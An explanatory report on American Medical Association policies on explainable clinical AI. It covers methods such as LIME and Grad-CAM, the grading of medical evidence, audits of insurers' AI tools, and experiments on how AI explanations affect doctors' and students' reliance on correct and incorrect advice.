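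The simplification is also the weakness. Imagine a program that estimates a patient's risk of serious bleeding. It gives everyone a risk of 10%, except people who are both over 75 and on a blood thinner, to whom it gives 60%. If LIME tries all four combinations and counts them equally, the best linear formula is:

Risk = −2.5% + 25% (if over 75) + 25% (if on a blood thinner)

| Over 75 | On a blood thinner | Program's estimate | Linear formula |
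|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | −2.5% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 22.5% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 22.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% | 47.5% |

A doctor treating an 80-year-old on a blood thinner would conclude from the formula that stopping the drug lowers the estimate by 25 points. In the program, the estimate falls by 50 points, from 60% to 10%. LIME normally gives more weight to the versions closest to the real patient, which reduces the error in this case, but the explanation then depends on how the software defines "close." The AMA council warns that LIME may also fail more often for patients who differ from the typical cases in the training data.

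#### Grad-CAM

The council names a third method, Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM), without describing it. Grad-CAM also draws a heat map, but it uses the neural network's internal values to do so. It calculates how strongly the score depends on each pattern the network has detected, then colours the places where the influential patterns appear. This takes far fewer runs than occlusion, but the map is usually coarse. An outside examiner may also lack access to the internal values, whereas occlusion sensitivity and LIME require only the ability to submit data and read the scores.

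### Paracetamol, genetic tests and a diagnosis by voice

After making its case, the council gives a counterargument, that medicine already accepts drugs and tests nobody can fully explain. Nobody fully knows how paracetamol relieves pain, yet Americans buy it without a prescription. Many genetic tests rely on a statistical link between a gene variant and a disease, with no known biological mechanism connecting them. The FDA prefers a drug company to know its drug's mechanism of action, which Duke University (2020) defines as a proven physiological explanation of how a medical product works. But the agency will approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown if the company proves that the drug is safe and effective.

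The comparison holds for whether a tool works. Researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool and count the deaths in each group, even if they do not know how the tool reaches its output.

However, paracetamol is the same molecule in every hospital, while a clinical model's performance depends on the hospital, as the Epic sepsis model showed. The results of a model's trial therefore apply less reliably to other hospitals than those of a drug trial. This is an argument for local testing and monitoring, which explanations of single outputs would not provide.

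The comparison also confuses the reasons for a decision about a patient with an explanation of how a drug or program works. A doctor has reasons for giving a particular patient paracetamol, such as a fever and a healthy liver, even if the drug's mechanism is unclear. A diagnostic program's output is itself a judgement about the patient, so if the program doesn't explain it, the doctor knows neither the reasons for it nor how the program reached it. Genetic tests are closer to AI in this respect, but a doctor can at least learn which variant the laboratory found.

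The council's last example is a program that a strict rule could keep out of use. Researchers trained it to recognise type 2 diabetes from recordings of 11 spoken words and reported an accuracy of over 70%. They suggested possible causes, such as an effect of blood sugar on the vocal cords, but the link is still unexplained. LIME might show that a certain pitch raised a patient's score, but the doctor still would not know how to interpret that.

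If such a program had a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, and one in ten of the people screened had diabetes, only 21% of those it flagged would have the disease. That is far too low for a diagnosis, but it might be enough to decide whom to send for a cheap blood test. A rule that allowed only explainable tools would prohibit that use.

The examination the FDA has suggested for generative AI would likewise test performance. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls this a "competency-based approach", inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. Medical boards license doctors largely on examinations and supervised practice, without an explanation of what happens in their brains. But doctors, unlike most software, can answer a colleague's questions about a particular patient and take responsibility for the answer.

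### Whether the policy follows from the report

The report supports the clause on trials well. If paracetamol is acceptable because of evidence from trials, an explanation cannot replace that evidence. The report also supports the route for exceptions, since that route could allow a tool like the voice test into practice.

The report gives much less support to the expectation that exceptions will be rare. The council writes that true explainability "may never be possible" for AI. If the policy requires a faithful account of how a model reached its output, nearly every modern tool will need an exception. Exceptions can be rare if an approximation such as a heat map is enough, but doctors would then be judging the approximation rather than how the model actually reached its output, which is less than the argument from autonomy calls for.

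The adopted definition requires an explanation to be interpretable and actionable but does not require it to be accurate, so in effect it accepts approximations. The linear formula for the bleeding program would meet the definition, since a doctor could easily understand it and act on it. Third parties could make up for this by also checking explanations against the program's behaviour, which in the bleeding example would only require comparing the last two columns of the table.

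Others have noticed a mismatch between what policymakers want and what the methods provide. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared the two using case studies of existing policies. Witzel's *Explainable AI Policy* calls on policymakers to challenge post hoc explanations, which all three of the council's methods produce. The council cites a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* whose title refers to the "false hope" of current approaches.

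The council's summary proposes that medicine "push for explainability while requiring safety and efficacy". This is more modest than the policy because it requires evidence of safety and efficacy but treats explainability as a goal. The report's arguments support this position better than they support a rule requiring explainability with rare exceptions. They would also support calling for explanations mainly where a doctor has the time and knowledge to use them, as with a suspicious area on a scan.

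### Trade secrets

Some manufacturers and scholars fear that explanations would reveal a product's workings to competitors. The AMA council traces this problem to patent law. A company can generally patent its software but not the underlying algorithm, because the Supreme Court held in *Gottschalk v. Benson* that mathematical formulas are generally not patentable. Companies in banking and finance therefore keep their algorithms as trade secrets, which the council compares to food manufacturers listing their ingredients but keeping the recipe secret. The council also mentions OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train a competing model.

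That accusation is about outputs, which any working product has to give its users. A logistic regression with 20 inputs, the same type of model as Epic's first, has 21 unknown numbers, the 20 weights and a constant. A competitor who can enter invented patients and see their exact scores needs only 21 well-chosen patients to work out those numbers, so withholding explanations would protect very little. The objection is stronger for a large neural network, because copying one takes a great many outputs and each explanation would give the copier more information.

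A company can often explain a model's output without revealing proprietary details. An independent examiner could run occlusion sensitivity or LIME on a product without seeing its code. In its draft guidance, the FDA similarly asks manufacturers to describe the type of model, its limitations and the data behind it in public summaries, but lets them leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

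The AMA's clause is less clear about who is entitled to an explanation. It cites a patient's right to transparency, but under the policy's definition of explainability, only a qualified human has to be able to understand the explanation. The council concedes that heat maps and similar methods are aimed at physicians, who would have to explain the results to the patient in their own words. As with the 2024 policy, only buyers can enforce the clause, for instance by making explanations a condition of a contract.

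### What manufacturers disclose and what the FDA asks for

The council's figures on disclosure are now mainly of historical interest. The council cites a review of the 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, in which 46% of manufacturers provided performance study results and 37% gave the test sample size. In another study, of 104 AI tools for reading medical images, fewer than half explained their output.

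The council presents the first set of figures as information that manufacturers failed to give the FDA, but the review it cites was about gaps in reporting. Manufacturers can keep confidential material out of public summaries, so the FDA may have seen more than the researchers did.

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices, 295 of them that year, according to PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a vendor's press release on software as a medical device (SaMD). The study covered by AuntMinnie found a similar total. The older percentages therefore describe fewer than half of today's devices and cannot show whether disclosure has improved since 2023.

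The FDA does not require a device to provide an explanation of its output. In ten non-binding principles issued with the Canadian and British regulators, it says that users should receive "the basis for decision-making when available". The AMA council points out that this could mean either that manufacturers must give the basis whenever there is one, or that they may omit it when it is too hard to derive.

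The draft guidance of January 2025 is more specific and more cautious. It says that explanations and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but that they "could also significantly mislead users" if a manufacturer designs them badly or does not test them on the intended users. The confidence that makes explanations attractive also creates the risk, because a heat map centred on the lung looks reassuring whether or not the diagnosis is right.

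The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to validate explanations through appropriate testing. It also asks them to describe any heat map that users can switch on or off, and how such settings might affect users' decisions. The draft does not prescribe a test, but the reader study it describes would suit the purpose. A reader study compares doctors' performance with and without the software, and is usually the main evidence for software that helps them read images. A manufacturer could add a third arm in which doctors see both the output and the heat map. If they accept more wrong diagnoses in that arm than with the output alone, the heat map is harmful.

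Such a study would measure whether doctors make better decisions when they act on the explanation, which the AMA's definition leaves out. The study alone would not satisfy the AMA's demand for independence, because the manufacturer would run it. But the FDA would review the results, and a regulator is one of the two kinds of third party the AMA's policy names.

The guidance is still a draft. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its "B-list", for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the FDA moved the final version to its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version may differ from the draft and will also be non-binding.

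## The dispute over whether existing explainability policy was enough

The AMA's 2025 explainability policy concerns how a program reaches its output. At the same meeting, delegates also considered how a program should show doctors the medical evidence behind its advice. Resolution 519 called for an AMA report within a year on how AI tools for clinical decision support could convey the quality and grading of that evidence. The state delegations of Washington, Montana, Arizona, Mississippi and Utah sponsored it with the American Academy of Family Physicians. The dispute was over whether the AMA needed the resolution, given its existing policies.

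### The case for a new policy

In the handbook that the American Medical Association gave delegates before the meeting, the sponsors argued that research now appears faster than doctors can read it, and cited an estimate that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can summarise that research in seconds. But developers often keep their algorithms secret, and a doctor is unlikely to be able to work out during a consultation what an answer is based on. The sponsors placed chatbots and decision support among the riskier uses of AI, above note-taking and administration. They pointed to two possible models, a scale that family doctors use to grade evidence and a "nutrition label" for digital products.

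The 73-day figure is a good argument for grading, because a reader who saw only the number would not know that it was a 2011 article's projection for 2020, not a measurement.

The ACR supported the resolution, according to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025). Radiologists had an obvious interest, since more than 75% of the roughly 1,000 clinical algorithms the FDA had cleared by then were for medical imaging. Dana Smetherman, the ACR's chief executive, said the college wants a qualified human expert to be able to explain an AI system. She described such an expert as "basically a person who could do the job of the AI" without its help.

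The American Medical Association's 2024 policy, H-480.931, defines a "qualified human" in nearly the same way. The association's summary describes this person as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service independently, without AI. If delegates meant the same thing in the 2025 explainability policy, a nurse could not decide whether an explanation is good enough, and neither could a doctor who cannot read the scan unaided.

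Smetherman's own examples of failure are cases of drift, set off by a different make of CT scanner or a change in image slice thickness from 5 mm to 3 mm. Drift does not change the published studies behind a product, so a grade based on those studies would not reveal it. She seemed to recognise this when she said that if a developer cannot tell the ACR how a product works, the ACR needs to be able to tell doctors and patients that it does work. That makes testing essential, even though an explanation is still desirable.

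### The objection and the vote

Radiology Business reported that the House of Delegates did not adopt Resolution 519 because the AMA already had policies on AI. It named nobody who had argued this, but the likely reasoning is that another policy might only repeat the others. H-480.931 already required health care AI to be transparent and evidence-based, and H-480.939 already made payment conditional on high-quality clinical evidence. The new explainability policy, which was before the same committee that week, would require an explanation of how a device reached its output.

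The report of the vote was wrong. The AMA's annotated committee report records that the committee heard "copious and passionate testimony" and recommended adoption, and that the House adopted the resolution unchanged. That document is marked preliminary, but the American Medical Association's later *Follow-Up on Implementation of Resolutions and Report Recommendations* (2026), a table dated 8 July 2026, also lists the resolution as adopted. It became policy D-480.951.

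When existing policy already covers a resolution, the AMA's procedure is to reaffirm the older policy "in lieu of" the new text. Delegates did this at the same meeting with a resolution on warning labels for sleep aids, but not with Resolution 519. The committee's summary of the testimony doesn't mention the objection. The confusion may have arisen because delegates reaffirmed three older AI policies that week as part of the explainability report.

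AuntMinnie's *ACR highlights key AMA meeting measures* describes a resolution on transparency and safety in clinical AI that ACR delegates worked on and the House adopted after amendment. Since Resolution 519 passed unamended, this was probably a different one, perhaps Resolution 507 on AI-generated content, which delegates replaced with an alternative text.

The "high-quality clinical evidence" in H-480.939 is evidence that the AI system works, whereas Resolution 519 was about the evidence for the treatments the system recommends. The sponsors listed four existing AMA policies on AI, and none mentions grading. The closest is D-480.956, in which the AMA wants criteria drawn from specialty guidelines and peer-reviewed research, but it applies to insurers reviewing claims, not to the tools doctors use.

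### How doctors grade evidence

Evidence-based medicine means using good clinical research to decide how to treat patients. The AMA council describes it as five steps: ask a question that a search can answer, find the research, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the result. A chatbot that recommends a drug finds and appraises the research where the doctor can't see it. The doctor can check the search if the chatbot shows its sources, and the appraisal if it also shows the grades given to the evidence.

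A level of evidence ranks a study by its design. Reviews that combine several randomised trials usually come at the top, followed by single trials, studies that observe patients without assigning treatments, and finally expert opinion. A grade turns the levels into a simple label for a recommendation. The scale the sponsors of Resolution 519 mentioned, the Strength of Recommendation Taxonomy (SORT), has three:

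| Grade | What supports the recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | Consistent, good-quality evidence on outcomes patients care about, such as deaths or symptoms |
| B | Inconsistent or limited evidence on such outcomes |
| C | Expert opinion, usual practice, or evidence only on markers of disease, such as blood pressure |

Another widely used system, Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation (GRADE), has separate ratings for the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. A panel can therefore make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for instance when the alternative is likely to be fatal.

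The AMA council cautions that every grading system has drawbacks and that some disadvantage certain study designs. For a rare disease, a large trial may never be possible, so the best available treatment keeps a low grade. A letter grade also means little unless the program names the system it comes from.

### A drug recommendation with and without graded sources

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which drug to add for a 70-year-old man who has type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack last year. (The drugs and studies here are invented.) The chatbot recommends drug X, which it describes as effective, well tolerated and suitable for people with heart disease. The doctor can either trust this answer or look everything up, but looking everything up removes most of the benefit of asking.

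A second version of the chatbot recommends the same drug but shows a source and a SORT grade for each reason:

| Reason for choosing drug X | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers blood sugar | Six randomised trials | C |
| Prevents further heart attacks | One small randomised trial | B |
| Safe with mild kidney disease | Expert panel, 2019 | C |

The first reason gets only a C, despite six trials, because blood sugar is a marker of disease. The doctor can now see that "effective" referred mainly to blood sugar, while this patient's greatest danger is another heart attack. If drug Y has a grade A for preventing heart attacks, it may be the better choice. The date of the expert panel is also useful, because expert groups usually update guidelines every three to five years, and the council cites research in which at least 20% of recommendations were out of date within three years of publication.

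An explanation of the chatbot's computation would instead show the doctor what influenced the answer. For example, software could remove the heart attack from the question and run the chatbot again, much as LIME alters a patient's data. If the chatbot still recommends drug X, the heart attack probably had little influence on the answer. That is useful to know, but it does not show whether drug X prevents heart attacks.

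Readers also cannot tell from the sources how the chatbot arrived at its answer. It may have composed the recommendation first and looked for supporting studies afterwards. The grades do not measure the chatbot's accuracy either. It could cite excellent trials of a drug but recommend the drug to the wrong patient because it misread a kidney test.

| What the doctor wants to know | What would show it |
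|---|---|
| Does this drug help patients like mine? | Graded sources |
| Which details of the case affected the advice? | An explanation of the output |
| How often is the chatbot's advice right? | A test on many cases |

Existing AMA policy dealt with the second and third rows. On the first, the sponsors of Resolution 519 had found a real gap.

They did not settle who should assign the grades. If a chatbot copies a grade from a published guideline, the doctor can check it against the guideline, but if the chatbot chooses the grade itself, somebody has to validate that too. Language models also sometimes invent facts and references, which the AMA council calls "confabulation" because "hallucination" already has a meaning in psychiatry. An invented trial with an A grade could do more harm than a recommendation with no citation or grade, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking.

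### What the council reported a year later

The AMA's Council on Science and Public Health delivered Report 7-A-26, which Resolution 519 had ordered, to the June 2026 meeting. The Council found no universally accepted definition of AI transparency or way to measure it. Researchers do not agree on which methods give faithful or useful explanations.

This is a problem for the previous year's explainability policy, which relies on regulators or specialty societies to judge developers' claims. Without an agreed measure, two societies could reach opposite verdicts on the same heat map, and a developer would not know in advance which standard to meet.

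The council also reported that explanations can create a false sense of understanding. It cited research suggesting that people may rely more on an AI system when it explains itself, even when it is wrong, because explanations "inflate perceived reliability without improving actual understanding". In 2025 the council had argued that explanations protect doctors' autonomy by helping them reject bad advice. The 2026 report does not reconcile the two positions, and still describes explainability as essential. Grades could mislead in the same way, since a busy doctor may think an A applies to the whole recommendation.

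#### Records that vendors do not control

The council's most original point was about record-keeping. It wrote that most health systems oversee AI through vendor logs and their own committees and policies. That worked reasonably well for earlier software, but a single visit may now involve several AI systems.

For example, one company's program listens to the consultation and writes the note, a second company's suggests a diagnosis, and a third company's recommends a drug. The first program leaves the patient's kidney disease out of the note. The third uses that note and recommends a drug that is unsafe for damaged kidneys. To find the error, the hospital has to ask all three companies for their logs, and each company has a reason to make its own product look good. The logs may not record the same things, or may no longer exist.

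The council therefore wants doctors and health systems to be able to see when an AI system was used and how its output entered the clinical workflow, without depending on "vendor-controlled logs". It did not specify what a record of this should contain. In the example, the hospital would need at least each program's name and version, the time, the output, and whether the doctor accepted or changed it.

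Existing policy already covered part of this issue, since H-480.931 calls for AI use that directly affects patient care to be documented in the medical record. But a note that the doctor used AI would not be enough to trace the kidney error, and the 2024 policy doesn't address who controls the underlying logs. The council made no recommendation on the subject, so its argument for independent records did not become AMA policy.

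#### The council's own sources

The report's references give a small example of why grading sources is useful. The council wrote that some AI tools have shown measurable benefits, such as closer adherence to guidelines, citing a Business Insider article about a tool at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. One of its sources on improving transparency is a post on Medium, a blogging site. The report also cites peer-reviewed papers, and readers can tell them apart from these sources only by checking the reference list.

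The AMA could have addressed this in 2025, when its Young Physicians Section proposed studying a grading system for Board of Trustees reports. Delegates referred the proposal for further study instead of adopting it.

### From "clearly conveyed" to "may include"

The AMA's annotated committee report for June 2026 shows how much of the council's main recommendation the delegates changed:

| | Council's proposal | Adopted text |
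|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Accurate verification and validation of recommendations | Sound clinical decisions by physicians |
| Quality of the evidence | To be clearly conveyed | No mention |
| Grading of the evidence | To be clearly conveyed | Something that information "may include", depending on the tool |
| Origin of the evidence | "Sources" | "Data sources" |

According to the committee, speakers strongly supported the report but worried that explainability is not always feasible. Someone also proposed an amendment to make clear that the physician, not the AI tool, has the final say on clinical decisions. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies making grading optional. A chatbot can display a published guideline's grade even if nobody can explain the chatbot's computation, and a doctor who has the final say needs to know how good the evidence is.

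A better reason for some flexibility is that a program looking for collapsed lungs on X-rays does not draw on medical literature when it reads an image, so it has no studies to grade. The words "depending on the tool" cover that case, but the word "may" also exempts the chatbot that recommends drugs from showing grades. Delegates could have written that a tool should show grades whenever its advice is based on published research.

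Changing "sources" to "data sources" adds an ambiguity, because the new term could mean either the studies behind a recommendation or the data used to train the model. A developer could name the training data without telling the doctor anything more about drug X.

Another vote at the meeting bears on the physician's role as final judge. A resolution on AI in medical records included a clause making doctors completely responsible for the accuracy of any record they create with AI, but delegates deleted it after speakers objected to placing sole responsibility on physicians. Yet delegates also loosened the requirement for information that would help doctors check AI recommendations.

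The House also rescinded D-480.951, the policy that began as Resolution 519, "as having been accomplished by this report". Formally it had been, since the policy called for a report and the council wrote one. But the report was supposed to recommend how tools should convey the quality of evidence. On that question, the council recommended that the AMA work with specialty societies, regulators and developers to "develop a framework", and set no deadline. Anyone who thought in 2025 that existing policy was enough had overlooked its gap on grading evidence. But a year later, the AMA had adopted little that would oblige developers to fill that gap.

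### The audit rule for insurers' tools

The same committee treated insurers' use of AI very differently. The Association for Clinical Oncology proposed Resolution 515 on "adverse determinations", which are decisions to deny, reduce or end coverage. Its members complained that insurers' tools often rely on data that lag behind cancer guidelines, some of which change monthly.

The sponsors also answered in advance the objection that existing policy was enough. The AMA already wanted a physician to make the final decision on coverage, but that did not oblige an insurer to disclose the reasoning or software version behind a refusal, which a doctor needs to appeal. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology (ASNC) reports that the House, at its November 2025 meeting, had also called for more regulatory oversight of AI in claims review. Resolution 515 added specific duties to these general positions.

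Its first clause commits the AMA to seek laws requiring insurers to disclose the clinical logic, the evidence and the version history of any AI tool used in an adverse determination. The original text required disclosure only to physicians, and delegates added the insured patient. The second clause calls for audits but originally set no timetable. Delegates added that audits must take place at least every year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines.

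Suppose a cancer guideline adds a new drug in February, and in March an insurer's tool denies coverage for it. The patient's doctor can see from the version history that the tool still follows last year's guideline, which is a strong ground for appeal. The guideline change should also have triggered an audit before the annual one. How often such audits happen will depend on what counts as "material", a term the resolution does not define. If every monthly update counts, an insurer could face a dozen audits a year for cancer drugs alone.

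#### Which tools the rule covers

The audit clause applies to any AI or algorithmic tool "used for clinical review", which in insurance means checking whether a treatment is medically necessary. Read alone, the phrase could also cover a hospital program that reviews patients' records, but the title, preamble and first clause of Resolution 515 all concern insurers. The AMA has also presented the audits as a rule for insurers. Henry lists them among the steps on health plans' use of AI, and the AMA press release *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* places them directly after the disclosures required of insurers and deals with clinical decision support separately.

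The AMA calls for yearly audits of insurers' programs that refuse drugs, but the text adopted from Report 7 sets no audit interval for the tools doctors use, such as chatbots that recommend drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* mentions the audits and the planned standards for decision support in a single sentence, so a reader might wrongly conclude that every clinical AI tool needs a yearly audit.

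The difference may be partly practical, since an auditor can compare an insurer's criteria with a written guideline. It may also be partly that doctors are used to opposing insurers. In a 2025 AMA survey cited by TechTarget, 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance on AI in prior authorization, the process by which an insurer approves treatment in advance. A strict rule for insurers also places no burden on doctors' own practices.

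The stated purpose of the audits in Resolution 515 is to ensure that a tool reflects current guidelines and standards of care. An audit could confirm this without measuring how often the tool wrongly refuses treatment, for instance because it misreads a patient's record. Delegates also did not say who should carry out the audits, only that they should be transparent, so an insurer could audit its own tool and publish the result. The 2025 policy, by contrast, bars developers from certifying their own products as explainable.

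## What experiments show about explanations and clinical trials

The AMA's 2025 policy relies on the assumptions that doctors are better at catching a program's mistakes when they see its reasons, and that a randomised trial can show whether a program is safe even if nobody can explain how it works. Researchers have tested the assumption about explanations mostly on written cases and stored images, and the one about trials in more than 100,000 women having breast screening.

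### The case against explaining single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that explanations help with individual patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, which the AMA council cited, they reviewed the available methods and the ways they fail. According to MIT News, they argue that the methods can describe broadly how a system works, but that their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial.

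If heat maps correctly show what a program relied on in 95 of 100 X-rays, a developer can use them to check whether the program generally relies on the right parts of the image. But a doctor with one patient cannot tell whether that patient's X-ray is one of the five with a wrong heat map.

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommended thorough validation, including external validation, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They cautioned against requiring explainability for clinical use. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a similar argument that Babic and colleagues made in *Science* the same year. They wrote that the decision still comes from the opaque model, so a rationale produced afterwards gives doctors only "ersatz understanding".

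If these critics are right, explanations should make doctors more willing to follow a program without making them better at spotting its errors.

### A biased model that showed its bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

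The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. The biased model's predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations, the biased predictions lowered it by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of explanation methods. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not make up for the bias.

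The explanations had shown the AI's fault, for example by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The AMA council had argued that any expert who saw a program recognising wolves by the snow around them would reject its results. These clinicians could see a nearly comparable fault, yet most of the harm from the biased AI remained.

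One possible reason is that the clinicians had to work out for themselves what a highlighted area meant. A written explanation might have made the fault easier to see.

### Written explanations in Wuhan

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations from language models on 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. One question concerned a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood.

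The students first divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and divided the points again. The researchers paid them by a rule that rewarded honest estimates. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the question bank, while the students averaged 61.7% on a separate set.

The experiment randomly assigned students to see explanations or not, and to receive either a single drug recommendation or the model's top two drugs with a probability for each. For the man with the heart attack, the model gave atorvastatin a probability of 70% and fenofibrate 30%, and its explanation included plausible reasons for both.

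Explanations raised the points placed on the correct drug from 87.4 to 93.7 when the model was right, but lowered them from 14.3 to 9.4 when it was wrong. The model was right almost three times as often as it was wrong, so the net effect was a gain of 3.3 points.

To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, one has to look at those who could have caught them. These are the students who favoured the right drug at first and then received wrong advice:

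| Points on the correct drug after advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student right at first, model right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Student wrong at first, model right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Student right at first, model wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Student wrong at first, model wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The explanations did the opposite of what the AMA council hoped. Students whose first answers were right lost more of their points when the wrong advice came with an explanation. Almost all the benefit went to students whose first answers were wrong and who corrected them after good advice.

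#### How much the explanations persuaded

Khanna and colleagues measured persuasion with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. They assumed that when the model is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. For the drug it recommends:

Odds after advice = odds before advice × 4a ÷ (1 − a)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy. A student with no idea of the answer puts 20 points on each drug, which makes the odds on the recommended one 1 to 4. At 73% accuracy, the formula gives that drug 73 points after the advice. A student who gives it 88 points acts as if the model were right 88% of the time.

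On average, students treated explained advice as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%. The students therefore trusted the model too much even without explanations, and explanations added three or four points. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to fluency. People tend to hesitate when they are unsure, so listeners learn to treat a confident explanation as a sign of accuracy, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

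Showing probabilities did not prevent the harm. When the model was wrong, explanations reduced the points students put on the correct drug by 6.6 if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 if they saw a single drug, though the smaller drop could have been chance. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. But students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still put 11.6 points on the correct drug, compared with 7.3 for those who saw a single drug and an explanation. The drop was larger with probabilities because students who saw them put more points on the correct drug when they had no explanation. This may be because the second drug on the list was sometimes the right one.

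#### What the result can support

The participants were students answering exam questions, although the paper often calls them physicians. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Another draft, Khanna and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports the same number of students and decisions, but a gain of 4.3 points when the model is right and a loss of 4.6 when it is wrong. The effects are in the same directions in both drafts, but the net gain is smaller in this one, at about two points.

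Khanna and colleagues argue for showing explanations selectively, for instance only when the model is very confident or only to less competent users. They estimate that showing explanations to everyone would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide and that the best selective policy would be worth $2.59 billion, assuming 500 million diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. On those assumptions, a gain of 3.3 points would be worth about $182 billion, a hundred times their $1.82 billion estimate. The dollar amounts should not guide policy until this gap is explained.

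### Experiments with practising doctors

An experiment with radiologists seems to support the AMA. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 published cases with scans to 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' experience. A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

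Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. Their data on how often radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis do not bear this out:

| Share adopting the model's diagnosis | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
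|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw its short answer. They accepted more correct diagnoses, including those with faulty explanations, which suggests that they were not checking the reasoning closely.

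The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases on which the model was equally right or wrong in all three forms, but this also removed cases where advice could have made a difference.

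The clearest warning comes from the ranked list, which resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors learn to write. Yet radiologists who saw it followed most of the wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

#### Family doctors and skin disease

A larger study found doctors harder to mislead. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin conditions to 153 primary care physicians. The physicians saw an AI program's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study, co-authored by Ghassemi, in August 2026.

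Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. But their accuracy had little room to fall, because without AI the physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases. With AI they did so in about 33%, although the program was right on roughly 79% of the images, so they often didn't put its correct answer first.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written reasons, but the margin of error included no difference. The one benefit of the reasons was that physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

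The same team tested 623 members of the public on a simpler task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. When the program was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with written reasons and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the reasons and by 14.6 without them. In a further comparison, medical students relied on the program more than physicians did. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said that experts can check an explanation against what they know, but for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence.

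Even physicians were affected by when they saw the program's answer. With written reasons, the share who were right only when the program was right rose by 19 points if they saw its answer before giving their own. That measure is crude, since a physician with an accuracy of 11.5% would miss both of two difficult images nearly four times in five without any AI. Still, asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first takes little effort.

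#### Specialists and cited sources

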